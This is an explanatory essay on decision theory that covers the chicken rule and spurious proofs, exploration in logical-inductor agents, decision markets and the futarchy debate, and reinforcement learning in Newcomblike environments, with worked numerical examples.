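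The chicken rule is named after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The agent threatens to take any action that its theory predicts it will avoid. Taking the action would make the prediction false, so a sound theory never contains one. The rule is therefore never triggered, and nothing about the agent is random. It takes the 10 every time, whereas an epsilon-greedy learner sometimes picks an action at random.

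Although the agent takes the 10, the theory doesn't prove "A is not 5". It therefore has a model, an interpretation under which all its axioms hold, in which A is 5. In such a model U is also 5, because that follows from the universe's code. These models play the role that trembles play in game theory, by supplying cases in which the agent takes the action it doesn't actually take. They contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary whole numbers, and one of these meets the theory's definition of a proof that the agent won't take the 5, although it is infinitely long when seen from outside. In these models the agent takes the 5 because the chicken rule fires, which causes trouble in the Troll Bridge problem, where the environment punishes the agent for acting for such a reason.

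### A version without an oracle

Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) compares the rule to the standard proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt. In that proof, a program simulates the predictor and does the opposite of whatever it predicts. An agent with the chicken rule likewise does the opposite of what its own reasoning predicts it will do.

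Nesov also describes a version for an ordinary computer. The agent only has to avoid predicting its action until it has decided, so it can apply the rule to proofs up to a certain length. Suppose the genuine proofs of what each bill pays are at most 1,000 lines long. If the agent could also prove a spurious value for the 10 in 1,000 lines, it could combine the two values to prove, in slightly more than 2,000 lines, that it won't take the 10. If it first applies the rule to all proofs up to that length, a sound theory can't contain the spurious proof. There is still a proof that the agent takes the 10, since anyone can run the program and write down every step, but it is too long for the agent to find before it acts.

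The designer has to know the 1,000-line limit in advance. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that the number of proofs the agent checks is part of its program, so raising it could also lengthen the genuine proofs. Nesov agreed that this could happen with some agents and said the method needs an upper bound that still holds after the change.

### Why not add a little noise?

Readers of these posts repeatedly suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting randomly, which would also prevent it from proving what it will do. Slepnev objected that this works properly only if all copies of the agent in the world make the same random choices.

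Slepnev's main example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take two boxes or only the second one. The first box always contains 1,000 dollars. The second contains 1,000,000 dollars if a predictor has forecast that the agent will take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The predictor forecasts by running the agent's program, so the universe runs it twice, once to fill the boxes and once for the actual choice.

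Suppose the agent is about to take both boxes, but each run has an independent 0.1% chance of taking only the second box by mistake. If the actual choice is a mistake, the predictor's run has probably not made the same one, so taking one box is worth only 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 dollars. Taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more, so the agent has no reason to change. If both runs always make the same mistakes, taking one box is worth 1,000,000 dollars and taking both is worth 1,000. As with the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma, the answer depends on whether the mistakes are linked. To link them, the designer has to specify where in the world the agent's copies are, and Slepnev wanted the agent to work that out itself.

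With the chicken rule, the theory proves from the universe's code that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000, because both runs have the same output. The rule excludes any other value, so the agent takes one box. A causal decision theorist would still object that the boxes are already full when the agent chooses. The chicken rule only ensures that the agent compares the values that follow from the universe's code rather than spurious ones, so it doesn't answer that objection.

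### Where the rule came from

The rule came out of online discussions of updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a whole policy for responding to observations, and judges each policy by what follows from its program adopting it. Slepnev turned a simple form of this idea into a program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). Slepnev's agent searched for proofs up to a maximum length and took the action with the highest value it could prove.

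Slepnev argued that a contradiction couldn't mislead this agent. If it could derive one from the assumption that it takes some action, it could also prove an enormous value for that action. It would then take the action, and the theory would be wrong. This argument is close to the chicken rule, but it works only if the agent proves the enormous value before it stops searching.

A reader described a related danger in the comments. Suppose a world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent relies on a program that assigns probabilities to statements. The program assigns 99% to "action 1 leads to 1" and 99% to "action 2 leads to 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements turn out to be true, so a test that penalises the program only for assigning high probability to false statements wouldn't detect the problem.

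Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov found the remedy in April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". That December, Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much neater result if the agent had an oracle, and Slepnev published the proof. The oracle removed the need for a maximum proof length, which Slepnev had disliked because nothing in the universe's program determines what it should be.

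### Agents that do without it

A few years later, Slepnev and others found that they could leave the rule out. They moved the theory into provability logic, which studies what theories of arithmetic can express in a restricted language about their own provability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). Statements in this logic are decidable, Slepnev notes in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, so an ordinary program can work out what such an agent does without an oracle.

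The new agent starts with the best possible outcome and checks whether any action provably leads to it. If one does, the agent takes it. Otherwise it moves on to the next-best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, it first looks for a proof that taking one box yields the contents of both, and then for a proof that taking both boxes does. A sound theory has neither proof, because the agent would act on it and get less, making the proven statement false. Next, the agent looks for a proof that taking one box yields the 1,000,000 dollars. It finds this proof and takes one box.

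Spurious proofs can still exist for this agent. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem it first looks for a proof that taking the 10 leads to 10 dollars, finds one, and takes the 10. This reasoning can be carried out within the theory, so the theory proves that the agent doesn't take the 5. It therefore also proves both "if A = 5 then U = 10" and "if A = 5 then U = 0". Neither does any harm, because the agent already has the best outcome. Comments on Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* conclude that, in general, such an agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

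Fallenstein (2015), in *Third-person counterfactuals*, proves that this agent chooses optimally if the theory rules out no action and assigns exactly one outcome to each, or if some action provably leads to the best outcome. Optimal here means best according to what the theory proves about each action. Fallenstein warns that in some universes these proofs give an intuitively wrong answer.

The new agent knows its own program as well as the old one did, so self-knowledge alone doesn't explain why the old one took the 5. The old agent rejected an action because of a proof that its value was low, even though the proof was valid only because the agent didn't take the action. A spuriously high value can't mislead an agent in this way, because the agent would act on it and make it false. Likewise, only estimates that were too low could mislead the learner with two bills.

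In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein had traced the problem to comparisons between actions. Fallenstein explains that an agent that only wants to reach a fixed target doesn't have the problem. If the target is 7 dollars, the agent needs a proof that some action yields at least 7, and it then takes that action. It relies only on a claim about the action it takes. Searching from the best outcome down amounts to starting with the highest possible target and lowering it until the agent can reach it.

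An agent with a default action is vulnerable again. Suppose it will take the 10 unless it can prove the 5 is better. A proof that "the 5 yields 5 and the 10 yields 1" would make it take the 5, and the claim about the 10 would then be true because the agent didn't take it. Fallenstein points out that realistic agents usually can't find the best action, let alone prove it is best, so looking for improvements on a default might seem more practical.

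The best-first agent behaves as if it had the chicken rule, even though the rule isn't written into it. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best possible outcome, and would take it. Comments on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* describe this as an implicit chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves something stronger for agents that check values in a fixed order. If the designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, the only order that guarantees the best result starts with the highest possible payoff for every action.

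Benson-Tilsen nevertheless finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and because it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule. The rule also ensures only that the theory proves at most one value for each action, and the theory may not prove any. Slepnev's agent then breaks down, which often happens in games between players with different payoffs. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities, since taking every action that has probability zero may only raise its probability to an infinitesimal amount.

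## Why do agents that predict themselves need exploration steps?

The chicken rule works for an agent that can prove what each action leads to. Many agents have to decide before they can find such proofs, so they need probabilities for mathematical facts they haven't worked out yet, including facts about their own output. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns such probabilities to logical sentences as a market would, so that no efficient trading strategy can profit from it without limit. An agent that relies on a logical inductor can still get stuck taking the 5 dollar bill. A threat to take the 10 that it never carries out no longer prevents this, so it has to actually take the 10 from time to time.

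### A market in sentences

A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence turns out to be true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on past prices. Over time, a theorem prover proves or disproves more sentences. The inductor sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

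This condition leads to good forecasts. If sentences priced at 30 cents kept turning out true half the time, a trader could grow rich by buying them all. *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the method, therefore lists calibration among the method's properties. This means that if the share of true sentences among those priced at about 30 cents settles at a stable value, that value is about 30%.

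The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, so the market also prices the sentence "the agent takes the 10 in round n". In a repeated five-and-ten problem, the agent can use the market's prices to calculate the expected payoff given each action, then take the action with the higher expected payoff.

These figures come from conditional bets, which are void if the condition fails. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. Suppose "the agent takes the 10" costs 0.20 and "the agent takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars" costs 0.15, which makes the conditional probability 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. The trader buys one share of the second sentence for 0.15 and sells 0.75 shares of the first for the same amount, so the net cost is zero. If the agent takes the 10, the trader gains 1 - 0.75 = 0.25 if the agent gets 10 dollars and loses 0.75 otherwise. If the agent takes the 5, both shares are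 worthless and the trader gains and loses nothing.

### One rich trader

Garrabrant uses that last case in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Suppose one trader in a logical inductor starts with most of the money. In each round, it spends everything on conditional bets that keep the expected payoff of taking the 5 at 5 and of taking the 10 at, say, 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate and its bets about the 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

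Other traders may bet correctly that taking the 10 pays 10, but they have too little money to move the price much, and their bets are void too. In an ordinary market, the rich trader would gradually lose its money to them. Here nobody wins or loses anything on the 10, so the market meets the definition of a logical inductor even though the agent takes the 5 forever.

The construction assumes that the market receives each round's result before the next round. If results take longer, the trader can use the same strategy on rounds that are far enough apart.

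Garrabrant's argument shows that some logical inductors fail, but not that all do. A commenter asked whether the rich trader was representative, and one researcher replied that the exact behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse, so theorists often have to study something like the worst case. The commenter had suggested adding traders who keep the probability of every action above ε without making the agent take those actions. This wouldn't make the rich trader lose money, because a conditional bet is settled only if the agent takes the action.

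Another commenter pointed out that an inductor would solve this problem if it respected simple logic and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. But the example stands in for harder problems, where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

### Settling the bets

Garrabrant's proposed fix is epsilon-exploration. Suppose the rich trader sells contracts that pay whatever the agent gets if it takes the 10 dollars and are refunded otherwise. The contracts are worth 10 dollars each, but the trader has to sell 100 per round to better-informed traders to keep the price at 4. Whenever the agent takes the 10, the rich trader loses 6 dollars per contract, or 600 dollars. If exploration makes the agent take the 10 in 1% of rounds, the average loss is 6 dollars per round, and a fortune of 60,000 dollars lasts about 10,000 rounds. The buyers also get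 richer, so the price becomes harder to hold down.

Once the trader can no longer hold the price below 5, the agent takes the 10 by choice. Garrabrant concludes that it takes the 5 in at most an ε share of rounds, in the sense of lower density:

lim inf (number of 5s in the first N rounds) / N ≤ ε

The guarantee rules out taking the 5 forever, but the agent can still go back to it for long stretches. The share of 5s has to keep returning to ε or close to it, but may rise well above ε in between. Suppose the agent takes the 5 in rounds 101 to 1,000 and the 10 in every other round up to 100,000. The share of 5s is 90% after 1,000 rounds and 0.9% after 100,000. If the pattern repeated in ever longer blocks, the lower density of 5s would still be below 1%.

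### Exploration that the agent cannot foresee

Exploration has to fall in rounds that traders can't tell apart from the rest, so a fixed schedule wouldn't work. If the agent took the 10 in every hundredth round, traders would learn to expect it only in those rounds. The rich trader could price the 10 correctly in rounds 100, 200 and so on, and make its false bets in the other rounds, where they would always be void. The agent would have plenty of data about the 10, but none from the rounds in which its estimate was wrong.

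A deterministic program can achieve this without an outside source of randomness, as Garrabrant explained in the talk *What Would I Do?* (2020). Take a program that goes left if the market gives "left" a probability below 1/2, and goes right otherwise. If the price of "left" repeatedly rose clearly above 50 cents, a trader could buy "right" for less than 50 cents at those moments and collect a dollar every time. If it repeatedly fell clearly below 50 cents, a trader could profit in the same way by buying "left". The price therefore approaches 1/2, and no efficient trader can predict which way the program will go.

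An agent can use a lower threshold to explore, for example by taking the 10 whenever the market gives that action a probability below 0.01. A share in "takes the 10" priced clearly below a cent would then be certain to pay a dollar, so traders bid the price up. If the price rose above a cent and the agent kept taking the 5, anyone selling those shares would profit. The price therefore ends up close to a cent, and the agent takes the 10 about 1% of the time. As with lower density, this frequency need not hold over every stretch of rounds, and Garrabrant notes that such programs may make the same choice many times in a row.

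Garrabrant also describes an agent that asks what it probably did, given that it won, and then acts with those probabilities. Suppose left always wins and right wins half the time. If the agent goes left with probability q, the probability that it went left given a win is

q / (q + (1 - q)/2) = 2q / (1 + q)

A q of 0.5 becomes 0.67, then 0.8, then 0.89, so the agent moves towards always going left. But without an exploration step, a q of 0 stays at 0, because an agent that is certain it will go right has no wins on the left to copy.

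When a listener called the exploration clause awful, Garrabrant agreed, but said it seemed to be the best available answer to spurious counterfactuals.

### From the chicken rule to epsilon-exploration

Demski, in *Troll Bridge*, traces a path from the chicken rule to this kind of exploration in four steps:

1. If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes it.
2. If the agent gives an action probability 0, it takes it.
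3. If the agent gives an action a probability below ε, it takes it.
4. The agent takes the action at random with probability ε.

The rule about proofs and the rule about probability 0 are the same if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly the sentences its theory refutes. Neither rule ever applies if the theory is sound.

The agent starts to actually deviate when the threshold rises from 0 to ε. An agent can give an action a tiny positive probability and never take it without proving anything false. But when a logical inductor gives the action a probability of 0.01 every round, it is forecasting how often the action will happen. If the action never happened, traders could sell shares in it for a cent each and never have to pay out. The agent therefore has to take the action in about 1% of rounds for the price to stay there. Ordinary epsilon-exploration differs from this rule only in using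 an outside source of randomness instead of the agent's own predictions.

The higher threshold is useful because a conditional estimate gets less reliable as its condition gets rarer. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem about efficient estimators, according to which conditioning on an event of probability p multiplies the error by 1/p. The five-and-ten problem shows why. The expected payoff of the 10 is

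10 × P(takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars) / P(takes the 10)

If the agent takes the 10 half the time, both probabilities should be 0.5, and the first would have to fall below 0.25 to make the 10 look worse than the 5. If the agent takes the 10 in only 1% of rounds, an error of just over 0.005 in the first probability is enough, because 10 × 0.0049/0.01 = 4.9. If it takes the 10 in one round in a million, an error 10,000 times smaller is enough. So an agent that only keeps each action's probability above 0 may have a value for every action, but a tiny error can change which action looks better.

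### Exploring less and less often

An agent with a fixed ε never stops making deliberate mistakes. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which sets out an idea of Garrabrant's, is about how the frequency of exploration could fall toward zero without the rich trader regaining its influence.

If the agent explores in round n with probability 1/2^n, the probabilities add up to 1, so exploration soon stops for good and a trader with enough money survives its losses. A probability of 1/n shrinks slowly enough for exploration to continue forever, as in Q-learning, so a trader that made false bets in every round would eventually run out of money.

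But the trader can choose when to bet. If it makes false bets only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent explores in those rounds with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to only 1. The agent could then keep making mistakes in those rounds forever, which matters if they are the important ones.

The solution in *Density Zero Exploration* is to give a positive weight p(X) to every set X of rounds that an efficient program can pick out, with all the weights adding up to 1. In the kth round belonging to X, that set contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring. If the set of all rounds has weight 1/2 and the powers of 2 have weight 1/4, then in round 1,024, the tenth power of 2, the agent explores with a probability of at least

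(1/2)(1/1,024) + (1/4)(1/10) ≈ 0.0255

compared with 0.001 under the simpler rule. Within each set, the total amount of exploration is unlimited, so a trader can't make false bets throughout any of them without going broke. Traders are efficient programs themselves, so they can't single out any other sets. The overall probability of exploring still falls to zero.

The agent also must not tie its exploration to a shrinking threshold. A reply to Garrabrant's talk describes an agent that explores whenever an action's probability drops below such a threshold. On a sparse set of days, one trader can make the action look bad while another buys enough shares in it to keep its price just above the threshold, so the agent never explores on those days. The shares are worthless, but if the threshold is 1/n and the days are the powers of 2, buying one share on each of those days costs a total of 1/2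 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar, plus a small margin. With a fixed threshold of 0.01, the second trader would pay more than a cent per share each time and eventually run out of money.

*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) raises a problem with proving that fading exploration never stops. The obvious proof is that if it did stop, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling shares in "the agent explores in round n". This proof may fail when results arrive late. Suppose a share sells for 1/n dollars in round n, and the result of that round comes out in round 2n. If a trader sells in every round, its possible debts grow without limit. If it waits for each result before selling again, it trades only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and its total earnings stay below 2 dollars.

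The author later withdrew the post as "not that relevant", because the problem disappears if there is an easily computed set of rounds whose results arrive in time, such as the powers of 2 in this example. With a weight of 1/4 on that set, the trader gets a price of at least 1/(4k) on the kth sale, and the total grows without limit.

### Exploring where others can see it

When a predictor is involved, an action that surprises others may have different effects from one they expect. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) therefore looks for a way to explore that others can foresee but the agent can't. It suggests consulting the market at an earlier stage of the market's computation. The market can't predict the exploration at that stage, but another player who computes for longer can.

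An early market also has less information, so the post has it choose only a policy for responding to later prices. That policy and the more developed market then determine the final action. One such policy for the prisoner's dilemma, called NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other player, for example 61% when it expects 60%. Two NicerBots would push each other towards full cooperation. An opponent who could see that the agent was trying this policy would have a reason to cooperate, and the agent would learn that the policy works well.

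According to the post, a shrewder opponent could still defect against NicerBot and hold out for an even more generous policy. It is also unclear how early the first stage can be. The agent should choose its policy before others respond to it, but after the market's prices have become meaningful.

### Decision markets

Human institutions can have the same problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the outcome of each option. The organiser then picks an option based on the prices and voids all bets on the other options.

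*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays the expert for improving a forecast, but only for the developer who is hired. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's figure needed no correction. If the expert corrects A's figure to 70% but pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert profits from the correction. This expert makes money by misreporting, whereas Garrabrant's rich trader only avoids a loss by betting falsely.

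Chen and colleagues fix this by choosing at random and dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen. Under a standard quadratic score, correcting A from 60% to 70% raises the expected score by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 if A gets the job. If the manager hires A with probability 0.05, the score is multiplied by 20, so the expected gain is 0.05 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.02. If the expert makes A more likely to be hired, the multiplier shrinks in proportion and the expected gain is still 0.02. Lowering B's figure from 80% to 65% reduces the expected score by 2 × 0.15² = 0.045, so the expert now loses by lying. Inverse-propensity estimation uses the same weighting.

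They also prove that the randomness is necessary. A scoring rule that always makes honesty the uniquely best report exists if and only if every option has a positive chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. If an option has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any given report. The same report is then best for both, but it can't be honest for both. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) write in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that experts have no incentive to be accurate about "actions that are never tested". The theorem concerns experts who care only about the score for their current forecast. An expert who trades repeatedly may still want to mislead the others first.

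The probabilities can be small, but then the organiser may have to pay out a lot. If the largest payment before weighting is 1 dollar and the organiser has 50 dollars, every option needs at least a 2% chance. Chen and colleagues also point out that the manager has to promise to sometimes hire the developer who looks worse, and experts may not believe the manager will keep that promise.

### The dispute over futarchy

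Futarchy is Hanson's name for governing with decision markets. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that such markets give the probability of an outcome given a decision, not the decision's effect. For example, if Tesla's board fired Elon Musk, that might reveal that the chair wanted to hurt the company. A market could therefore predict a low share price if Musk is fired, even if the firing itself would help.

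Dynomight argued that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays 1 dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. If other traders might discover what coin B is, a contract on B is worth more than 59 cents, because buyers will probably get their money back if B always lands tails. Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can make people always bid their true beliefs while bets are refunded below some closing price, because payouts can't depend on a flip that never happens, much as in Chen's proof.

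Soares replied that this reasoning fails for a buyer whose own bid makes coin B win, because that buyer can't count on a refund and so shouldn't bid more than the coin is worth. On this view, prices for options that are unlikely to be chosen may be badly wrong, but the market can still choose correctly. Dynomight answered that traders know different things, so each learns something new about the coin from the closing price. Soares also suspected that a rich enough manipulator could push the market towards a bad option, since better-informed traders could never win the manipulator's money on bets that don't settle. This kind of manipulation is Garrabrant's construction with a human trader, and one commenter pointed out the link to the five-and-ten problem.

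*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* discusses how Bolton Bailey turned the coin example into a real market. Traders priced coin B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, until the organiser revealed B's nature 24 hours before trading closed, and the prices were right by the close.

Dynomight then proposed a version in which the market may close before the secret comes out. Each day, the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing and an equal chance of revealing coin B's nature. Suppose B is the favourite and has a probability h of being the coin that always lands heads. If the market closes first, a contract bought at price U gains h - U on average. If the secret comes out first, it gains 1 - U with probability h and is otherwise refunded. A fair price therefore satisfies

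(h - U) + h(1 - U) = 0, so U = 2h / (1 + h)

With h at 0.59, B costs 74 cents. Even with h at 0.45, it would cost 62 cents, so the market could choose a coin with a 45% chance of heads over one with a 60% chance.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are biased, but blames this on new information arriving after traders set the price and before the organiser decides. Hanson would have the organiser let insiders trade and announce the timing of the decision just beforehand. If the timing is uncertain, the organiser could hold a market at each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option.

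Hanson adds that prices conditional on random decisions would also remove the bias, and a commenter on Dynomight's post recommended epsilon-exploration. Suppose that 5% of the time the organiser ignores the prices and picks one of the two coins at random, and that bets settle only in those cases. The random pick gives no information about coin B, so a contract on it is worth 59 cents again. But each coin's bets now settle only 2.5% of the time, so the stakes have to be 40 times as large to give traders the same expected reward.

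Randomly adopting bad policies could also be harmful. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have accepted, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

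## Does a random trial show what a deliberate choice would do?

Exploration gives an agent data about actions it would otherwise avoid, but only from rounds in which it took them unexpectedly. If others respond to what they expect from the agent, the same action can have different consequences once the agent takes it regularly.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an applicant for a security guard job, in a world where everyone explores with a small probability. The interviewer wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. To use invented figures, suppose the interviewer rereads the code every month before renewing the contract, the job pays 3,000 dollars a month, and the guard could sell a stolen object for 2,000. The guard steals as an exploration step in one month out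 of 200. The interviewer can't foresee the theft, or sees no point in punishing a single anomaly, so the guard keeps the job and makes 5,000 dollars that month. From its records, the guard estimates that stealing earns 2,000 dollars more than honesty. But if the guard starts to steal by choice, the interviewer sees this in the code and hires someone else. The guard then earns nothing and can't correct its estimate, because it no longer has anything to steal.

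### Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor

Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, makes the loss easy to calculate. The agent takes 5 or 10 dollars, and also gets a bonus of 100 dollars times the predicted probability that it takes the 5. With A for the bill it takes:

U = A + 100 × P(A = 5)

The prediction comes from the agent's own market in sentences, so it is based on exactly the information the agent has. That information doesn't reveal when the agent will explore.

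Suppose ε is 0.01, split evenly over both actions, so that the agent takes each bill at random in 0.5% of rounds. Once the market has learned how the agent behaves, the payoffs are:

| The agent usually takes | Predicted probability of the 5 | Payoff in rounds with the 5 | Payoff in rounds with the 10 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 5 | 0.995 | 104.50 | 109.50 | 104.53 |
| the 10 | 0.005 | 5.50 | 10.50 | 10.48 |

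In both rows, the 10 pays 5 dollars more than the 5, because the prediction for a round doesn't depend on which bill the agent then takes. An agent that starts out taking the 5 switches to the 10 because its exploratory 10s pay more. The market's prediction then shifts to the 10, and the bonus falls from 99.50 dollars to 50 cents. The agent has switched from a policy worth about 105 dollars per round to one worth about 10.50. It doesn't switch back, because its exploratory 5s now pay only 5.50.

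If the agent takes the 5 in a share p of rounds and the market predicts this share correctly, the average payoff is

10 - 5p + 100p = 10 + 95p

Each additional percentage point of 5s costs the agent 5 cents in bills and adds a dollar to the bonus. The agent never sees this when it compares rounds, because the bonus depends on p and not on which bill it takes in a given round. Exploring less doesn't help, because the 10 comes out 5 dollars ahead of the 5 at every ε.

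The agent's estimates correctly describe what happens when it takes the 5 unexpectedly, but not what happens when the market expects it to. They are mismatched values, like the -90 for going right after a cosmic ray.

### An opponent who imitates the agent

Garrabrant describes the same failure in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent and predicts the agent's actions about as well as the agent does. Suppose again that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates with the same probability it assigns to the agent cooperating.

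If the agent cooperates in 99.5% of rounds, so does the opponent. The agent then averages 3 × 0.995 = 2.99 when it cooperates and 5 × 0.995 + 0.005 = 4.98 when exploration makes it defect. It learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to predict this. Once both defect in 99.5% of rounds, the agent averages 1.02 when it defects and 0.015 when it cooperates. Its overall average has fallen from about 3 to about 1.

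The agent can see the opponent becoming less cooperative. But in any given round, the opponent's choice doesn't depend on whether the agent explores, so the agent treats its own choice and the opponent's as independent. If the opponent cooperates with probability c, defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 4c and cooperating has an expected payoff of 3c, so defecting is better for every c.

### When the predictor foresees exploration

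A stronger predictor can reverse these results. Suppose the predictor in Garrabrant's Newcomb problem has enough computing power to work out when the agent will explore and which bill it will take. Taking the 5 during exploration then pays 105 and taking the 10 pays 10, so the agent learns to take the 5.

The stronger predictor changes only what the agent learns from its trials, so the two policies are worth the same as before. An agent that usually takes the 5 averages 0.995 × 105 + 0.005 × 10 = 104.53 dollars, and one that usually takes the 10 averages 10.48.

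The predictor doesn't have to foresee every trial. If it foresees a share f of them and the agent usually takes the 5, an exploratory 10 yields 10 when foreseen and about 110 otherwise, or 110 - 100f on average. This is less than 105 when f is above 5%. Against the imitator, an exploratory defection yields 1 if foreseen and about 5 if not, so cooperation survives when f is above 1/2, the same threshold as for linked slips between two copies.

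The agent must still be unable to foresee its own exploration. So in Garrabrant's problem, a random trial shows the policy's consequences only if the predictor knows something about the agent that the agent doesn't.

### Reinforcement learning with predictors

Self-driving cars may already face a mild form of this problem. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive driving style, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. The trial will probably favour careful driving, because it prevents accidents and makes journeys only slightly longer. But once many careful self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they avoid risks, other drivers may cut them off and refuse them right of way. Careful driving would then take longer than it did in the trial and lose some of its safety benefit. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues use this example in *Reinforcement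 Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) to introduce environments in which rewards depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its actions.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the predictor expected one-boxing, the reward is 10 for taking one box and 15 for taking both. If it expected two-boxing, the rewards are 0 and 5. The predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability that the policy assigns to it, so always one-boxing gives 10 and always two-boxing gives 5.

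Bell and colleagues prove that the usual kind of learner can't settle on one-boxing. Their theorem covers any learner that meets two conditions: its estimates of action values become accurate if its policy converges, and in the long run it takes only actions with the highest estimates. Q-learning and SARSA meet the first condition if they explore forever with suitable learning rates and the environment responds continuously to changes in the policy. If such a learner's policy converges, the limit must be strongly ratifiable, which means that every action the policy takes has the highest expected reward of all available actions, given that the agent follows this policy. Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing whether the agent is a known one-boxer (15 instead of 10) or a known two-boxer (5 instead of 0), so two-boxing passes this test and one-boxing fails it.

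If the learner does not explore forever, the policy it converges to only has to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that the actions it takes are equally good. Every policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. An agent that starts as a one-boxer can therefore remain one if it never tries two-boxing. Exploration corrects an agent that wrongly avoids the 10 dollar bill, but here it moves an agent away from the best policy.

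Forced randomness can also leave an agent stuck with a bad policy. In a coordination game, two players get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the opponent samples its actions from the agent's own policy, "always b" is strongly ratifiable. When the agent explores a alone, the opponent plays b and the agent gets 0. So b does better in the trials, although both players would get twice as much if they both chose a.

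Some learners never settle. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where it expects to find the agent. The best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner can't settle on this policy because it always favours one city, where Death then finds it. A softmax learner, which gives actions with similar estimates similar probabilities, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners in a version where the agent gets 10 for escaping, 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo and 0 for meeting Death in Damascus. The best policy there is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which gives both cities an expected reward of 6.67. The learners reliably found this policy as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

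But slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues proved that softmax learners of this kind almost surely never converge in a three-action problem they constructed. They suspect the same is true in rock-paper-scissors when a loss scores −10, a win scores 1 and the opponent chooses its moves with the agent's own probabilities. In five runs of that game with ε at 0.01, epsilon-greedy learners kept switching their preferred action, and stayed with each one for longer and longer.

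A policy that never settles can still perform well. Suppose a simple learner plays Garrabrant's Newcomb problem without seeing the prediction and keeps only one running average per bill. It usually takes the 5, and the predictor adjusts immediately whenever the learner's policy changes. The first exploratory 10 pays 109.50, so the learner switches to the 10. The next round pays only 10.50, the average for the 10 drops to 60, and the learner returns to the 5. It takes about 18 more exploratory 10s, or about 3,600 rounds, before that average exceeds 104.50 again. The learner then switches to the 10, receives a low payoff and returns to the 5. Its policy never converges, but it earns close to 104.50 dollars per round.

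Bell and colleagues' conditions on long-run frequencies allow this kind of behaviour in Newcomb's problem. The behaviour depends on where the learner starts, because a learner that starts by taking the 10 gets less when it explores by taking the 5, and so never changes. It also depends on the learner not knowing the current prediction. Garrabrant's agent knows the prediction, so it can attribute the fall in its payoff to the smaller bonus and still conclude that the 10 is worth 5 dollars more.

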